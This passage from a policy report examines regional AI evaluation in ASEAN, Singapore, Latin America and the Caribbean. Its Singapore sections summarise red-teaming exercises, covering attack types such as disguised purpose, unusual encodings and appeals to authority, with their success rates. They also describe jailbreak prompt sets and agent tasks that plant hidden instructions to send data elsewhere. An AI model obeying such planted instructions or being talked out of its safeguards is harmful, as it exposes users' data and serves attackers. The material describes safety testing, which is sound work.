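A proposal on AI normally starts in the Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI), where specialists from the member states discuss it. It then goes to the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM) and on to the yearly ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN). The most important proposals also go to the member states' leaders, who held summits in May and November 2026.

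ASEAN's digital officials set up WG-AI in March 2024, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, chairs the group. WG-AI drafts regional frameworks, carries out joint studies, runs workshops and develops assessments for particular industries. Its partners include Microsoft and Google, and it held two of its 2025 meetings alongside events with those companies. If WG-AI ever oversees tests of their models, it will need the same kind of conflict-of-interest rules as the Africa AI Council.

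ASEAN's *2025 Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) extended WG-AI's work to AI safety, laws and standards, and encouraged other ASEAN bodies to consult the senior digital officials about AI projects. These consultations should reduce duplication with the separate programme of AI work that ASEAN's science ministers had welcomed in ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024).

Suppose Thailand wanted ASEAN to test how readily new models help criminals run online scams. Thai officials would take a draft to WG-AI, where one government might ask who would pay and another might object to publishing the results. The group would revise the draft until no government opposed it. Senior officials would then check its cost and whether it fit ASEAN's other plans, and the ministers would approve it. The ministers met in mid-January in 2025 and 2026, so a draft that wasn't ready by then could wait a year unless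 they approved it in writing. It might not need to go to the leaders, since ASEAN launched its 2024 AI guide at a ministers' meeting.

Scams would be a good subject for a first joint test because the governments already agree they are a serious problem. The digital ministers have a working group on scams, and its members could tell the evaluators which tricks criminals use. The evaluators could also do much of the testing on public products, without asking developers for special access.

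### Consensus, non-interference and the economic exception

The ASEAN Charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus. A proposal can pass if no government blocks it, even if some dislike it. If the members cannot agree, their leaders may choose another way to decide, but they would have to agree on that too.

The consensus rule affects a text long before it reaches the ministers, because officials remove sentences they expect another government to reject. They might replace a duty to share test results within two days with encouragement to share them "where appropriate".

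The Charter also commits members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. A report that an American model helps hackers would not obviously breach this principle, but the Indonesian government might see a breach in a report that one of its ministries had connected the same model to its benefits system without proper safeguards. A regional evaluator could avoid most such disputes by reporting on models and leaving each government to check how its own ministries use them.

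Results about foreign models can also cause trouble, because members have different ties to the countries that develop them. On 16 November 2026, The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported that Malaysia wanted to work more closely with China on AI rules. A day later, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japan and ASEAN had launched a partnership on AI safety and security, according to *ASEAN* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. A government seeking Chinese investment may not want a regional body to publish a poor result for a Chinese model. Members could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to run the same tests on the leading American and Chinese models and to publish all the results on a fixed date.

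The Charter has one exception that lets some members go ahead of others. Under the "ASEAN Minus X" formula, members that are ready can start carrying out an economic commitment while the rest catch up. But all members must first agree to use the formula, so one objecting member can still block it.

AI can reasonably be counted as an economic matter. The digital ministers belong to ASEAN's economic side, and Malaysia listed the safety network among its "Priority Economic Deliverables", according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). But testing whether a model helps with biological weapons looks more like a security matter, which the exception does not cover.

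A few willing members could also cooperate outside the formula. In 2022 Laos, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore began a joint electricity trading project without waiting for a grid that connects the whole region. Three or four digital ministries could test models together under a memorandum and let others join later. They could not present the results as ASEAN's own without every member's agreement, but a hospital in Manila would probably care more about whether the results were accurate.

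### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia championed the network, known as ASEAN AI SAFE, during its year as ASEAN chair. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it in Bangkok in January 2025. A policy centre hosted by MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government agency, then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members. ASEAN's leaders adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October.

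The declaration opens with the members' shared interest in unlocking AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). The network will be voluntary and non-binding and will respect national sovereignty, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. CADE lists the network's tasks as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines and supporting national and regional safeguards. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) gives a similar list and adds partnerships with industry and ASEAN's foreign partners.

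Neither list includes testing models, although Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* files the declaration under "Design and testing standards". A government that wanted the network to test models could argue that research and safeguards require it. Another government could object that the leaders never agreed to this, and under the consensus rule that objection might be enough to block testing. It would be safer for the ministers to name testing as a task.

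ASEAN's digital ministers did not set up shared testing when they met in Hanoi in January 2026. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the ministers had endorsed the declaration and that the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) puts WG-AI in the lead on AI safety and describes the network as a supporting mechanism. It mentions sharing best practices, exploring uses of AI and setting up sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Sandboxes come closest to testing, but they usually cover only products that companies choose to submit.

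The secretariat in Kuala Lumpur will therefore support a working group with a Singaporean chair. This could work well if Malaysia organises the members and Singapore, which already tests AI systems, provides technical help. The arrangement also makes it hard for the secretariat to start a testing programme that the working group does not want.

The network's starting date has slipped. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, first expected the network to be formally established by early 2026 (Kao 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). By July 2026 he was saying that it "will be formally established within this year" (Kao 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). The leaders' last summit of the year ended on 17 November, and by early December ASEAN did not appear to have announced the network's formal opening.

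If it hasn't opened by the next ministers' meeting, two years will have passed since they first endorsed the project. Singapore will then be chairing ASEAN for 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026) reports that Singapore's plans for the year include wider use of AI, shared AI tools and easier movement of data across borders. Shared tests would fit easily among those tools.

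### The guides, the roadmap and the digital economy agreement

ASEAN wants the network to help governments apply guidance it has already issued. The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, launched in February 2024, gives principles and practical advice for designing and using traditional AI, such as a bank's credit-scoring program. A supplement from January 2025, the *Expanded ASEAN Guide*, covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. IMDA describes the supplement as addressing six risks from the first guide and exploring the risks of highly advanced models. The supplement's recommendations also cover testing and assurance, so a sponsor of joint testing would not be introducing a new idea.

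The *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap* covers 2025 to 2030 and gives governments practical tools for implementing responsible AI. Like the guides, it is not binding. A ministry in Cambodia could use these documents to write sensible rules for a chatbot, but it would still have no independent evidence about the model behind the chatbot.

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) has more legal force. Members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026, and *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement* (Ariffin, 2026) calls it the first region-wide, legally binding agreement of its kind. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). The early projects concern digital payments, digital identities and electronic trade documents. The agreement should enter into force 180 days after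 signing (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026, *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*), which would be in mid-May 2027.

Kao describes the AI part of DEFA as cooperation on emerging technologies. This could give evaluators a firmer basis for exchanging methods, but it does not oblige developers to hand over models. If ASEAN governments later want binding commitments on AI testing, DEFA might still be a better place for those commitments than the safety network, because it will bind its members once it enters into force and allows them to move at different speeds.

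### What the voluntary form gains and loses

The network's supporters can argue that governments joined because it placed so few obligations on them. Digital Policy Alert lists ten states that adopted the declaration, every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, which was admitted the same day. They range from Singapore, which has its own testing team, to Laos and Myanmar, which have very few AI specialists. MyDIGITAL says the network takes account of these differences so that every member can take part. If the declaration had made testing models a binding duty, Laos would have had to promise staff it does not have. Singapore might have had to break confidentiality agreements with developers if members were also bound to share results.

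DEFA complicates this argument, because ASEAN governments evidently accept binding rules when they expect to gain from them, though such rules are slow to negotiate. Talks on DEFA began in 2023, and Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the agreement had taken several years and reflected members' differing readiness, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). The network's declaration took only nine months from the ministers' first endorsement, but governments then lost much of the time saved because they still had to settle how the network would operate.

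Critics can reply that an agreement this easy to reach is also easy to ignore, since developers and members can refuse the network's requests without penalty. A government may decline to send an expert, withhold its test results or take no action on a warning. The members with the most to share may also be the most reluctant, because they risk losing trained staff and exposing developers' secrets.

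A body without legal power can still be useful if it tells governments something they did not know. Phar and Li argue in the Jakarta Post that a crisis line between Washington and Beijing will not protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of frontier technology (*A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, 2026). A voluntary network could help by testing models that anyone can download, but it would struggle to warn governments about a closed model before its release.

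### Two shared procedures that already work

ASEAN's medicines regulators have a voluntary procedure for joint assessment. A company submits the same application to several countries, and the regulators that want to take part review it together. Each country then decides whether to approve the medicine. The procedure began in the late 2010s with support from the World Health Organization, and it seems to have assessed only a few products in its first years. The European Medicines Agency recommended 104 medicines for approval in 2025. The difference may be partly because companies can still apply to each ASEAN country separately and may prefer to start with the largest markets.

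The medicines procedure is voluntary for regulators, but a company that wants to sell a medicine in Vietnam must give the Vietnamese regulator its data either way. Joint assessment saves work for authorities that already have power over the company. The AI network has no such power, because a developer can usually release a frontier model in Southeast Asia without approval. Even a well-run AI procedure might therefore attract fewer applicants than the medicines one.

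The medicines regulators had also spent almost two decades aligning their requirements, including the format of applications, before they began joint assessments. They are still working on common methods, and in May 2026 the leaders looked forward to applying a new guideline on pharmaceutical testing methods, according to ASEAN (2026). AI evaluators in the region could start with a much simpler step, a standard report that states which version of a model they tested, what tools and budget the model had, how many attempts it made and what counted as success. Malaysia and Vietnam could then compare their results without running tests together.

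Some ASEAN members can run a shared system without the rest, as they do with the ASEAN Customs Transit System. It lets a lorry cross several countries with one customs declaration and one financial guarantee. It began operating in 2020 with six countries, and Myanmar has since become the seventh. Traders can already use it on the routes it covers, although four of ASEAN's eleven members are still outside it. ASEAN reports that its leaders have asked officials to help two of the four, Brunei and Indonesia, join.

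Unlike the AI network, the customs system rests on a binding agreement, and customs officers can stop a lorry that breaks the rules. But the system took 22 years to start after governments signed the original agreement in 1998, and an AI evaluator that took that long would come too late to be useful. The customs case supports letting a few members begin early, but it gives little reason to expect a treaty to produce a working evaluator soon.

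Both procedures rely on governments' domestic powers. The AI network could do the same if its members put testing clauses in their purchasing contracts and all accepted the network's report as proof. Governments that were not ready could add the clause later.

### Signs that the network is becoming an evaluator

A formal opening ceremony would say little about whether the network will test anything. The following developments would be better evidence.

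| Sign | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mandate | Ministers name model testing as one of the network's tasks | Another general commitment to AI safety |
| Technical staff | Engineers who run tests, whether permanent or on loan from members | A secretariat that only organises meetings |
| Published tests | A method that another team can repeat, with the results for named models | A list of recommended testing tools |
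| Shared results | Several governments receive the same finding in time to act on it | A workshop about a test that one country ran earlier |
| Independence | The network publishes a result that a developer or a member dislikes | Reports that developers may veto |

Staffing will probably be the earliest sign of whether the network will run tests, because it could borrow a few people before its members agree on a larger programme. Even four or five engineers could repeat a published test on an open model and show the other members how they did it. If the secretariat still employs only policy officers after a year, it is probably becoming a discussion forum. That would have some value, but governments should then look elsewhere for test results.

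The partnership with Japan could provide some of the missing skills. Japan belongs to the international network of AI institutes, and in January 2026 its digital minister and ASEAN's ministers issued the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. ASEAN reports that Kao proposed WG-AI and the safety network as channels for this work. The network would learn more from a joint test with Japanese evaluators, attended by staff from several ASEAN countries, than from a series of seminars.

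The network will also need a quick way to deliver urgent findings. ASEAN already has a regional computer emergency response team, and the ministers want national teams to use it to share information and respond to incidents together. If a test showed that a new model could break into a widely used banking system, the network could send a warning through those teams the same day.

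## Using Singapore as the region's test centre

Singapore already has the testing team that ASEAN's safety network lacks. It has brought most of its neighbours together to test AI products, and it has led joint exercises with institutes as far away as Kenya and Canada. A neighbour could ask it for help without waiting for ASEAN to reach consensus. But nearly all of Singapore's published work concerns bias, leaks of private data and the strength of safeguards, so it is better prepared to check a ministry's chatbot than to test whether a frontier model can hack a bank.

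### The institute and its tools

Two organisations run Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, is the designated institute and leads the research. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) develops policy, deals with foreign governments and shares the technical work, according to the AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page.

The centre has had a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars (about US$39 million) since October 2022. The grant also pays for work on other "trust technologies", such as ways for companies to share data safely, so its size is a poor guide to how much Singapore spends on testing AI. Singapore does not appear to publish a separate budget or staff count for the institute. About a dozen Singaporean contributors seem to have worked on each of its two largest joint exercises, which suggests a team that is capable but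 much smaller than Britain's.

Singapore also gives away its testing software. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes AI Verify, a framework and toolkit for checking AI systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up in 2023, maintains the toolkit with member companies that include Google, Microsoft and IBM. The foundation's other main tool, Moonshot, sends sets of prompts to a language model and scores the answers. A Cambodian ministry could install Moonshot for free but would still need suitable prompts in Khmer and people to check the scores.

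Besides its memorandum with Britain, Singapore has working partnerships with several institutes. It worked with Japan to translate safety tests, with Canada to study the consistency of automated judges, and with South Korea to test agents. In early 2025 it was also co-leading the international network's testing work, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

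### Two red-teaming challenges

IMDA ran the first Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, to find out how readily language models repeat cultural stereotypes. On 5 November, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology met in person. They came from nine Asian countries, five of them in ASEAN: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. More than 300 people from seven of the nine countries joined an online round in December, according to IMDA.

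Each country first chose the kinds of bias that worried it most. Thailand, for example, chose national identity, economic status and geography, while India included caste. The experts then used English and a regional language to question four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which the national programme AI Singapore develops for Southeast Asian languages. The organisers told the experts to behave like ordinary users, not attackers.

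An attempt succeeded if the model gave a biased answer. Because people disagree about bias, annotators worked from a guide meant to reflect each country's view of what was harmful. IMDA's *Executive Summary* reports 1,335 successes from the half-day event, 86.1% of which took a single prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked especially well.

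Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the experts' language skills affected the figure. Because the figure is a share of the successes rather than a success rate, it would also be high if the experts wrote more prompts in their own languages, even for a model that was equally biased in those languages and English.

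The second challenge, in January 2026, fixed some of these problems. More than 80 people took part from 14 countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste. They tried to make simulated AI applications, such as a coding assistant and a vending machine, reveal a hidden piece of text called a flag. Nobody had to debate whether an attack had worked, and because each participant had different flags, nobody could copy an answer. The participants had three hours for seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language. The applications ran on SEA-LION or Google's Gemma 3.

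IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) groups the attacks into four types and gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request through wording or choice of language | 48% | 59% |
| Using unusual spellings or encodings | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or local customs | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

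The regional-language applications were clearly weaker than the English versions against two types of attack, about equal against one and stronger against one. The English versions were not very secure either. The report says they effectively recognised the hidden purpose of requests, but 48% of attacks that hid their purpose got through.

A participant on Cambodia's team used a simple question to obtain a flag in Khmer at the first attempt, but needed 58 attempts with the same question in English. Luck may explain part of the difference, because the same question in Khmer failed when only the hidden text was different. An evaluator would have to repeat each attack many times before drawing conclusions about Khmer.

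The comparison has other weaknesses. Practice on one set of challenges may have helped participants with the other. Both models have about 27 billion parameters, and this version of SEA-LION is built on Gemma, so the results may not apply to larger or unrelated models. The applications were also designed to be breakable. But the challenge showed that people from Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar can find faults that an English-speaking team would miss. Singapore's participants found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English, which a machine-translated test would probably not have revealed.

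### Joint tests with other institutes

Singapore, Britain and the United States led the international network's pilot joint test in November 2024. Singapore then led a larger exercise on safeguards in early 2025, which covered ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes translated up to 699 prompts into each language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran all the prompts on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked them.

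On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually worse than in English, by up to about 10 to 15%. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers in more than 5% of cases in six languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Often a model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. Some translated prompts also no longer tested what they were meant to test. For example, a request about copying a T. S. Eliot poem did not test copyright for reviewers who applied Canadian law, because the copyright had expired in Canada.

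The next exercise, in mid-2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages for Singapore's part, along with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send somebody's data elsewhere.

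In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other passed 23%. These figures count both unsafe behaviour and incompetence as failure, since an agent could fail a harmless task by not managing to use a tool. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed this way. Translation caused some of the failures in other languages, because a tool could stop working if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code.

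Automated judging also worked less well than it had for conversations. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually more lenient than the humans. A neighbouring state with a less widely used language should therefore not accept a report from Singapore based on automated scores alone.

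A smaller project with South Korea dealt more carefully with agents that seem safe only because they are incompetent. The two institutes gave three agents 12 routine office and customer-service tasks and scored accuracy and safety separately. If an agent never reached the step at which it could leak data, the evaluators marked the safety question "not applicable" instead of treating the agent as safe, and they kept count of these cases. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports that no agent was fully accurate and fully safe across all the tasks. Each institute also built its own test environment, to see whether the set-up affected the findings. Singapore and a neighbour could check each other's work in the same way.

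None of these joint exercises covered Lao, Khmer, Thai, Vietnamese or Burmese. Malay was the only Southeast Asian language in the 2025 exercise on safeguards, and the exercise on agents included none. The red-teaming challenges are so far Singapore's main published work with its neighbours' languages.

### Singapore and dangerous capabilities

A test of safeguards shows whether a model complies with harmful requests, while a test of dangerous capabilities shows whether it could carry them out. A model may write a phishing email on request but be very bad at breaking into a network. One that refuses every harmful request may be very dangerous once somebody gets around its safeguards.

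Singapore's challenges and joint tests mostly addressed the first question. Britain led the cybersecurity part of the 2025 exercise, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that the AI Office was one of three members that ran those evaluations. Singapore has not published anything comparable to Britain's Zero Energy test, though it may have done confidential work.

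Singapore has much of what it would need to test models for severe cyber risks. Its national supercomputer has enough chips to run large open models. The Digital Trust Centre's director, Lam Kwok Yan, is a cybersecurity researcher who has worked with police forces, regulators and banks in the region, according to NTU's *Our People*. But Singapore would have to spend months building realistic tests and persuade developers to provide versions of their models without safeguards. For now, neighbouring states will learn more about these risks from Britain's reports.

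### How a hub could serve Laos or Cambodia

Singapore's earlier exercises suggest how a standing testing service for its neighbours could work, although it has not announced one. Suppose the Lao Ministry of Technology and Communications wants an assistant that answers citizens' questions in Lao and can look up their records. The ministry is choosing between two products, and none of its staff has tested an agent before.

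The ministry would start with a request of a page or two. The request should describe the decision the ministry has to make, the records the assistant could see and the mistakes the ministry could not accept, such as telling a caller about a neighbour's debts. Singapore and the ministry would agree on a pass mark before testing began, so that neither could adjust it to suit the result.

Singapore's engineers would build a copy of the service with invented records. Lao officials would write the requests themselves, including the indirect and colloquial ones that a translator might miss. The ministry was Laos's partner in the 2026 challenge, and it could ask the people it sent there to help. Singapore would run the tests, and Lao speakers would review the answers.

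That review would take the most staff time for Laos. With 156 tasks, as in the 2025 exercise, testing two products would generate 312 records to read. If each record took ten minutes and two people read it independently, the work would take 104 hours in total, or 13 person-days. A small ministry could manage this once or twice a year, but not for every new version of every model.

The report should go to the ministry in full, including the logs of what each assistant did. Lao officials could not tell from a score alone whether an assistant had leaked a birthday or a bank balance. The ministry would then choose a product, ask the company to fix its assistant, or give the assistant access to fewer records. Singapore would have no say in that decision. After a major update, the two teams could repeat the tests the product had failed.

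The procedure works because the supplier wants the contract and therefore has a reason to cooperate. It would work less well if Cambodia asked whether a new frontier model could hack its banks. The developer would have no contract to lose, Singapore might have no suitable test, and even if the developer granted access, it might forbid Singapore to share the results. Singapore could at least pass on public warnings from other institutes and help Cambodian officials work out which of their systems were exposed.

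### What Singapore gains and why neighbours might hesitate

Singapore would benefit from serving as the region's test centre. Its companies operate across the region, so a leak in Phnom Penh can easily affect a customer in Singapore. Each test would also produce examples in languages that Singapore's researchers know less well. IMDA already plans to turn data from the first challenge into automated tests, and AI Singapore could learn where SEA-LION fails. If neighbours adopted Moonshot and AI Verify, Singapore would have more influence over regional standards, and its testing companies would have more customers. According to GovInsider, the government launched a pilot in early 2025 partly to help the market for outside AI testing grow at home and abroad.

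These benefits also give neighbours a reason to be careful. In its report on the 2026 challenge, IMDA describes itself as an economic developer, a regulator and a "social leveler". AI Singapore developed one of the models in both challenges and supplied Singapore's team. An Indonesian company with a competing model might reasonably ask whether Singapore's institute would judge its model fairly. One remedy would be to have another country's laboratory test Singaporean products.

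Neighbours might also worry about remaining assistants in somebody else's project. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the international network's first three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya progressed from reviewing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks, but no published record shows it running a model. No published record shows Canada running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

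Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to analyse and publish the results. Laos could not do all of this in its first year. It might reasonably let Singapore run the whole of its first test, since otherwise there would probably be no test. But Laos should receive the prompts, the scoring rules and the full records, and one of its engineers should sit with the Singaporean team. For the second test, that engineer could run part of the work in Vientiane using Moonshot. If Laos is still only reviewing answers after three or four tests, it will be relying on Singapore to supply its tests and will have gained very little capacity of its own.

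Data protection is easier to handle. A government should not send citizens' real records abroad for a test, and it rarely needs to, because invented records work just as well. The test may still reveal how a ministry's systems are organised, so the agreement should specify who can see that information and when Singapore must delete it.

### A laboratory in Singapore and a coordinator in Kuala Lumpur

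If Malaysia built a full testing team at the ASEAN AI SAFE secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, the secretariat could become Singapore's rival. That would split a small pool of experts between two cities. It makes more sense for the secretariat to coordinate and for Singapore to provide the main laboratory.

The secretariat could collect requests, help ministries write them and recommend which to handle first when there are too many. It could also send each report to the governments that need it. Going through the secretariat would reassure members that do not want to ask a richer neighbour for favours. But it would add a step, so a government with an urgent problem should be able to contact Singapore directly and inform the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur afterwards.

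Singapore should not be the only laboratory for long. Universiti Sains Malaysia, Indonesia's national research agency, Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency and Hanoi University of Science and Technology were partners in both challenges. Any of them could repeat a sample of Singapore's tests, which would catch mistakes and leave the region with some testing capacity if Singapore's priorities changed.

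Singapore's year as ASEAN chair, in 2027, is a good opportunity to try this. Its theme is "Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships", according to AsiaOne's *Deeper integration, wider partnerships as Singapore takes ASEAN helm in 2027* (2026). Baharudin reports that Josephine Teo, the digital minister, wants ASEAN members to align their approaches to AI governance and has promised more investment in shared language models, governance toolkits and training for the region, but she did not promise a testing service.

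Other ministers have spoken about testing mainly as a global matter. In September 2026, foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan called for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). The same month, senior minister of state Tan Kiat How said that countries could find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). A working service for Laos and Cambodia would give Singapore a practical example to support these proposals.

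Teo also warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", in which every country tries to own everything from chips to applications. She argued that countries should instead be able to govern AI well and choose their own technology partners. Her argument supports a shared laboratory, since Laos does not need to own one to make good decisions, but it also means that Laos should be free to take its next request elsewhere.

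During 2027, Singapore could chair ASEAN, lead its working group on AI and run the tests, which is a lot of influence for one member. It could ease concerns about this by letting the secretariat choose the first two or three requests and by publishing the terms of the service before testing starts. One pilot in Lao and one in Khmer would be enough for the first year. Both should finish before Singapore hands over the chair, so that the other members can use the pilots' reports to decide whether to continue.

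## Shared oversight efforts in Latin America and other regions

Latin American governments have held joint meetings on AI since 2023, and researchers from several countries have built a language model together, but neither effort has produced a regional evaluator. No Latin American state belongs to the international network of AI institutes, so none can share what it learns there with its neighbors, as Singapore can in Southeast Asia.

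### The ministerial declarations

The first ministerial summit on AI ethics took place in Santiago, Chile, in October 2023. According to the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), one aim of the summit was to form a working group that would lead to an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean. Such a council could have hosted shared testing, but three years later it does not appear to exist.

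Colombia held a separate summit in Cartagena in August 2024. Its technology ministry, MinTIC (2024), lists 17 participants, including Argentina, Brazil and Chile but not Mexico. Ministers there supported the Santiago working group instead of starting a rival group. The summit's stated purpose was to exchange good practice and develop joint strategies for AI's risks, neither of which requires testing.

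Ministers met again in Montevideo in October 2024 and approved the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024), a roadmap for 2024 and 2025. The *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) lists the roadmap's five priority areas: governance and regulation, talent and the future of work, protection of vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. UNESCO and the development bank CAF provide support. Ministers also confirmed the working group as a forum for dialogue, a more modest role than preparing a council.

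The roadmap expired at the end of 2025, and in June 2026 ministers in Santo Domingo approved a new one for 2026 and 2027 with much the same priorities. More than 20 countries also agreed to set up a group of specialists in disinformation and AI, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. This is the closest the declarations have come to creating a technical team. With a few engineers and a mandate, the group could test how readily chatbots write false election news in Spanish, Portuguese or Haitian Creole. It would need access only to public products, as would the scam tests suggested for ASEAN.

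Two newer agreements add more political support than testing capacity. In November 2026, ministers agreed in Madrid to create the Ibero-American AI Alliance. La Prensa's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) lists responsible and safe AI among the alliance's aims, and Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) reports that the text would go to heads of state and government for adoption. Spain and Portugal have seats on the EU's AI Board, so their officials could train Latin American colleagues through the alliance, though they could not pass on developers' secrets.

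In early December, La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) reported that 24 countries had approved the eLAC2028 digital agenda in São Paulo. Its supporters want the region to produce technology as well as consume it. Brazil now chairs the process and could propose joint testing, but it would need other governments to contribute staff. The Andean Community could adopt binding law for its four members, but it has no rules on AI testing.

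### Latam-GPT: building a model together

Latam-GPT is the region's most substantial shared technical project on AI. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads it, working with universities, libraries, foundations and public bodies from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Partners contributed texts that are scarce in the training data of most US models. By 2025 the collection exceeded eight terabytes, and Brazil had supplied the most documents.

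CENIA launched the first version in February 2026 as an open model that others could build services on. It cost about $550,000, well under 1% of what Britain's AI Security Institute receives each year, and the money came mostly from CAF and CENIA's own funds. The team trained the model on Amazon's cloud. The cost was low partly because the team started from Llama 3.1, which Meta had already trained and released.

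The team's evaluation work seems to have focused on language and knowledge of the region, which the model was built for. During development, CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, predicted that it would perform roughly like GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from 2022, and do better on Latin American subjects. Tests for dangerous capabilities would have been a low priority for a model so far behind the most advanced ones.

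Some of this experience would carry over to testing foreign models. Engineers who have trained a large open model can also run one, and the partners have already agreed on who contributes what. The project also planned to move to a computer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, designed with 96 Nvidia H200 chips in 12 servers. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one server would have just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model. The same model would need two servers of the older H100 chips.

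But the partners joined to get a model of their own, and testing somebody else's would not give them one. Testing also needs different people, since a linguist who can find good Peruvian court records for a training set may not know how to build a simulated company network. The project gave CENIA no practice in negotiating access to a closed model, because Llama's weights were public. A team that trains Latam-GPT also has a conflict of interest, so it should not hold the secret questions used to compare the model with competitors.

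A sensible first test would compare Latam-GPT with the version of Llama it started from. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to, and a ministry planning to use Latam-GPT would want to know whether it had. Evaluators from two or three other countries could run the comparison on the project's computers. CENIA's partners would be unlikely to run a credible evaluator of other models if they would not accept an unfavourable report on their own.

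### The Caribbean: sharing the review of other people's tests

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has 15 full members, ten of which have fewer than half a million people. UNESCO helped the region produce an AI policy roadmap in 2021, covering subjects such as governance, skills, culture and disaster resilience. The roadmap gives governments a common starting point for their own policies, but it did not create a testing team.

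The region's medicines review is a better model for an evaluator. CARICOM's public health agency, CARPHA, runs the Caribbean Regulatory System from Trinidad and Tobago. A company submits one application to CARPHA, usually for a medicine that a trusted foreign regulator or the World Health Organization has already approved. CARPHA's reviewers check that the product matches the approved version and that its quality is acceptable, without repeating the full assessment. They then recommend it to member states, and each government makes its own decision.

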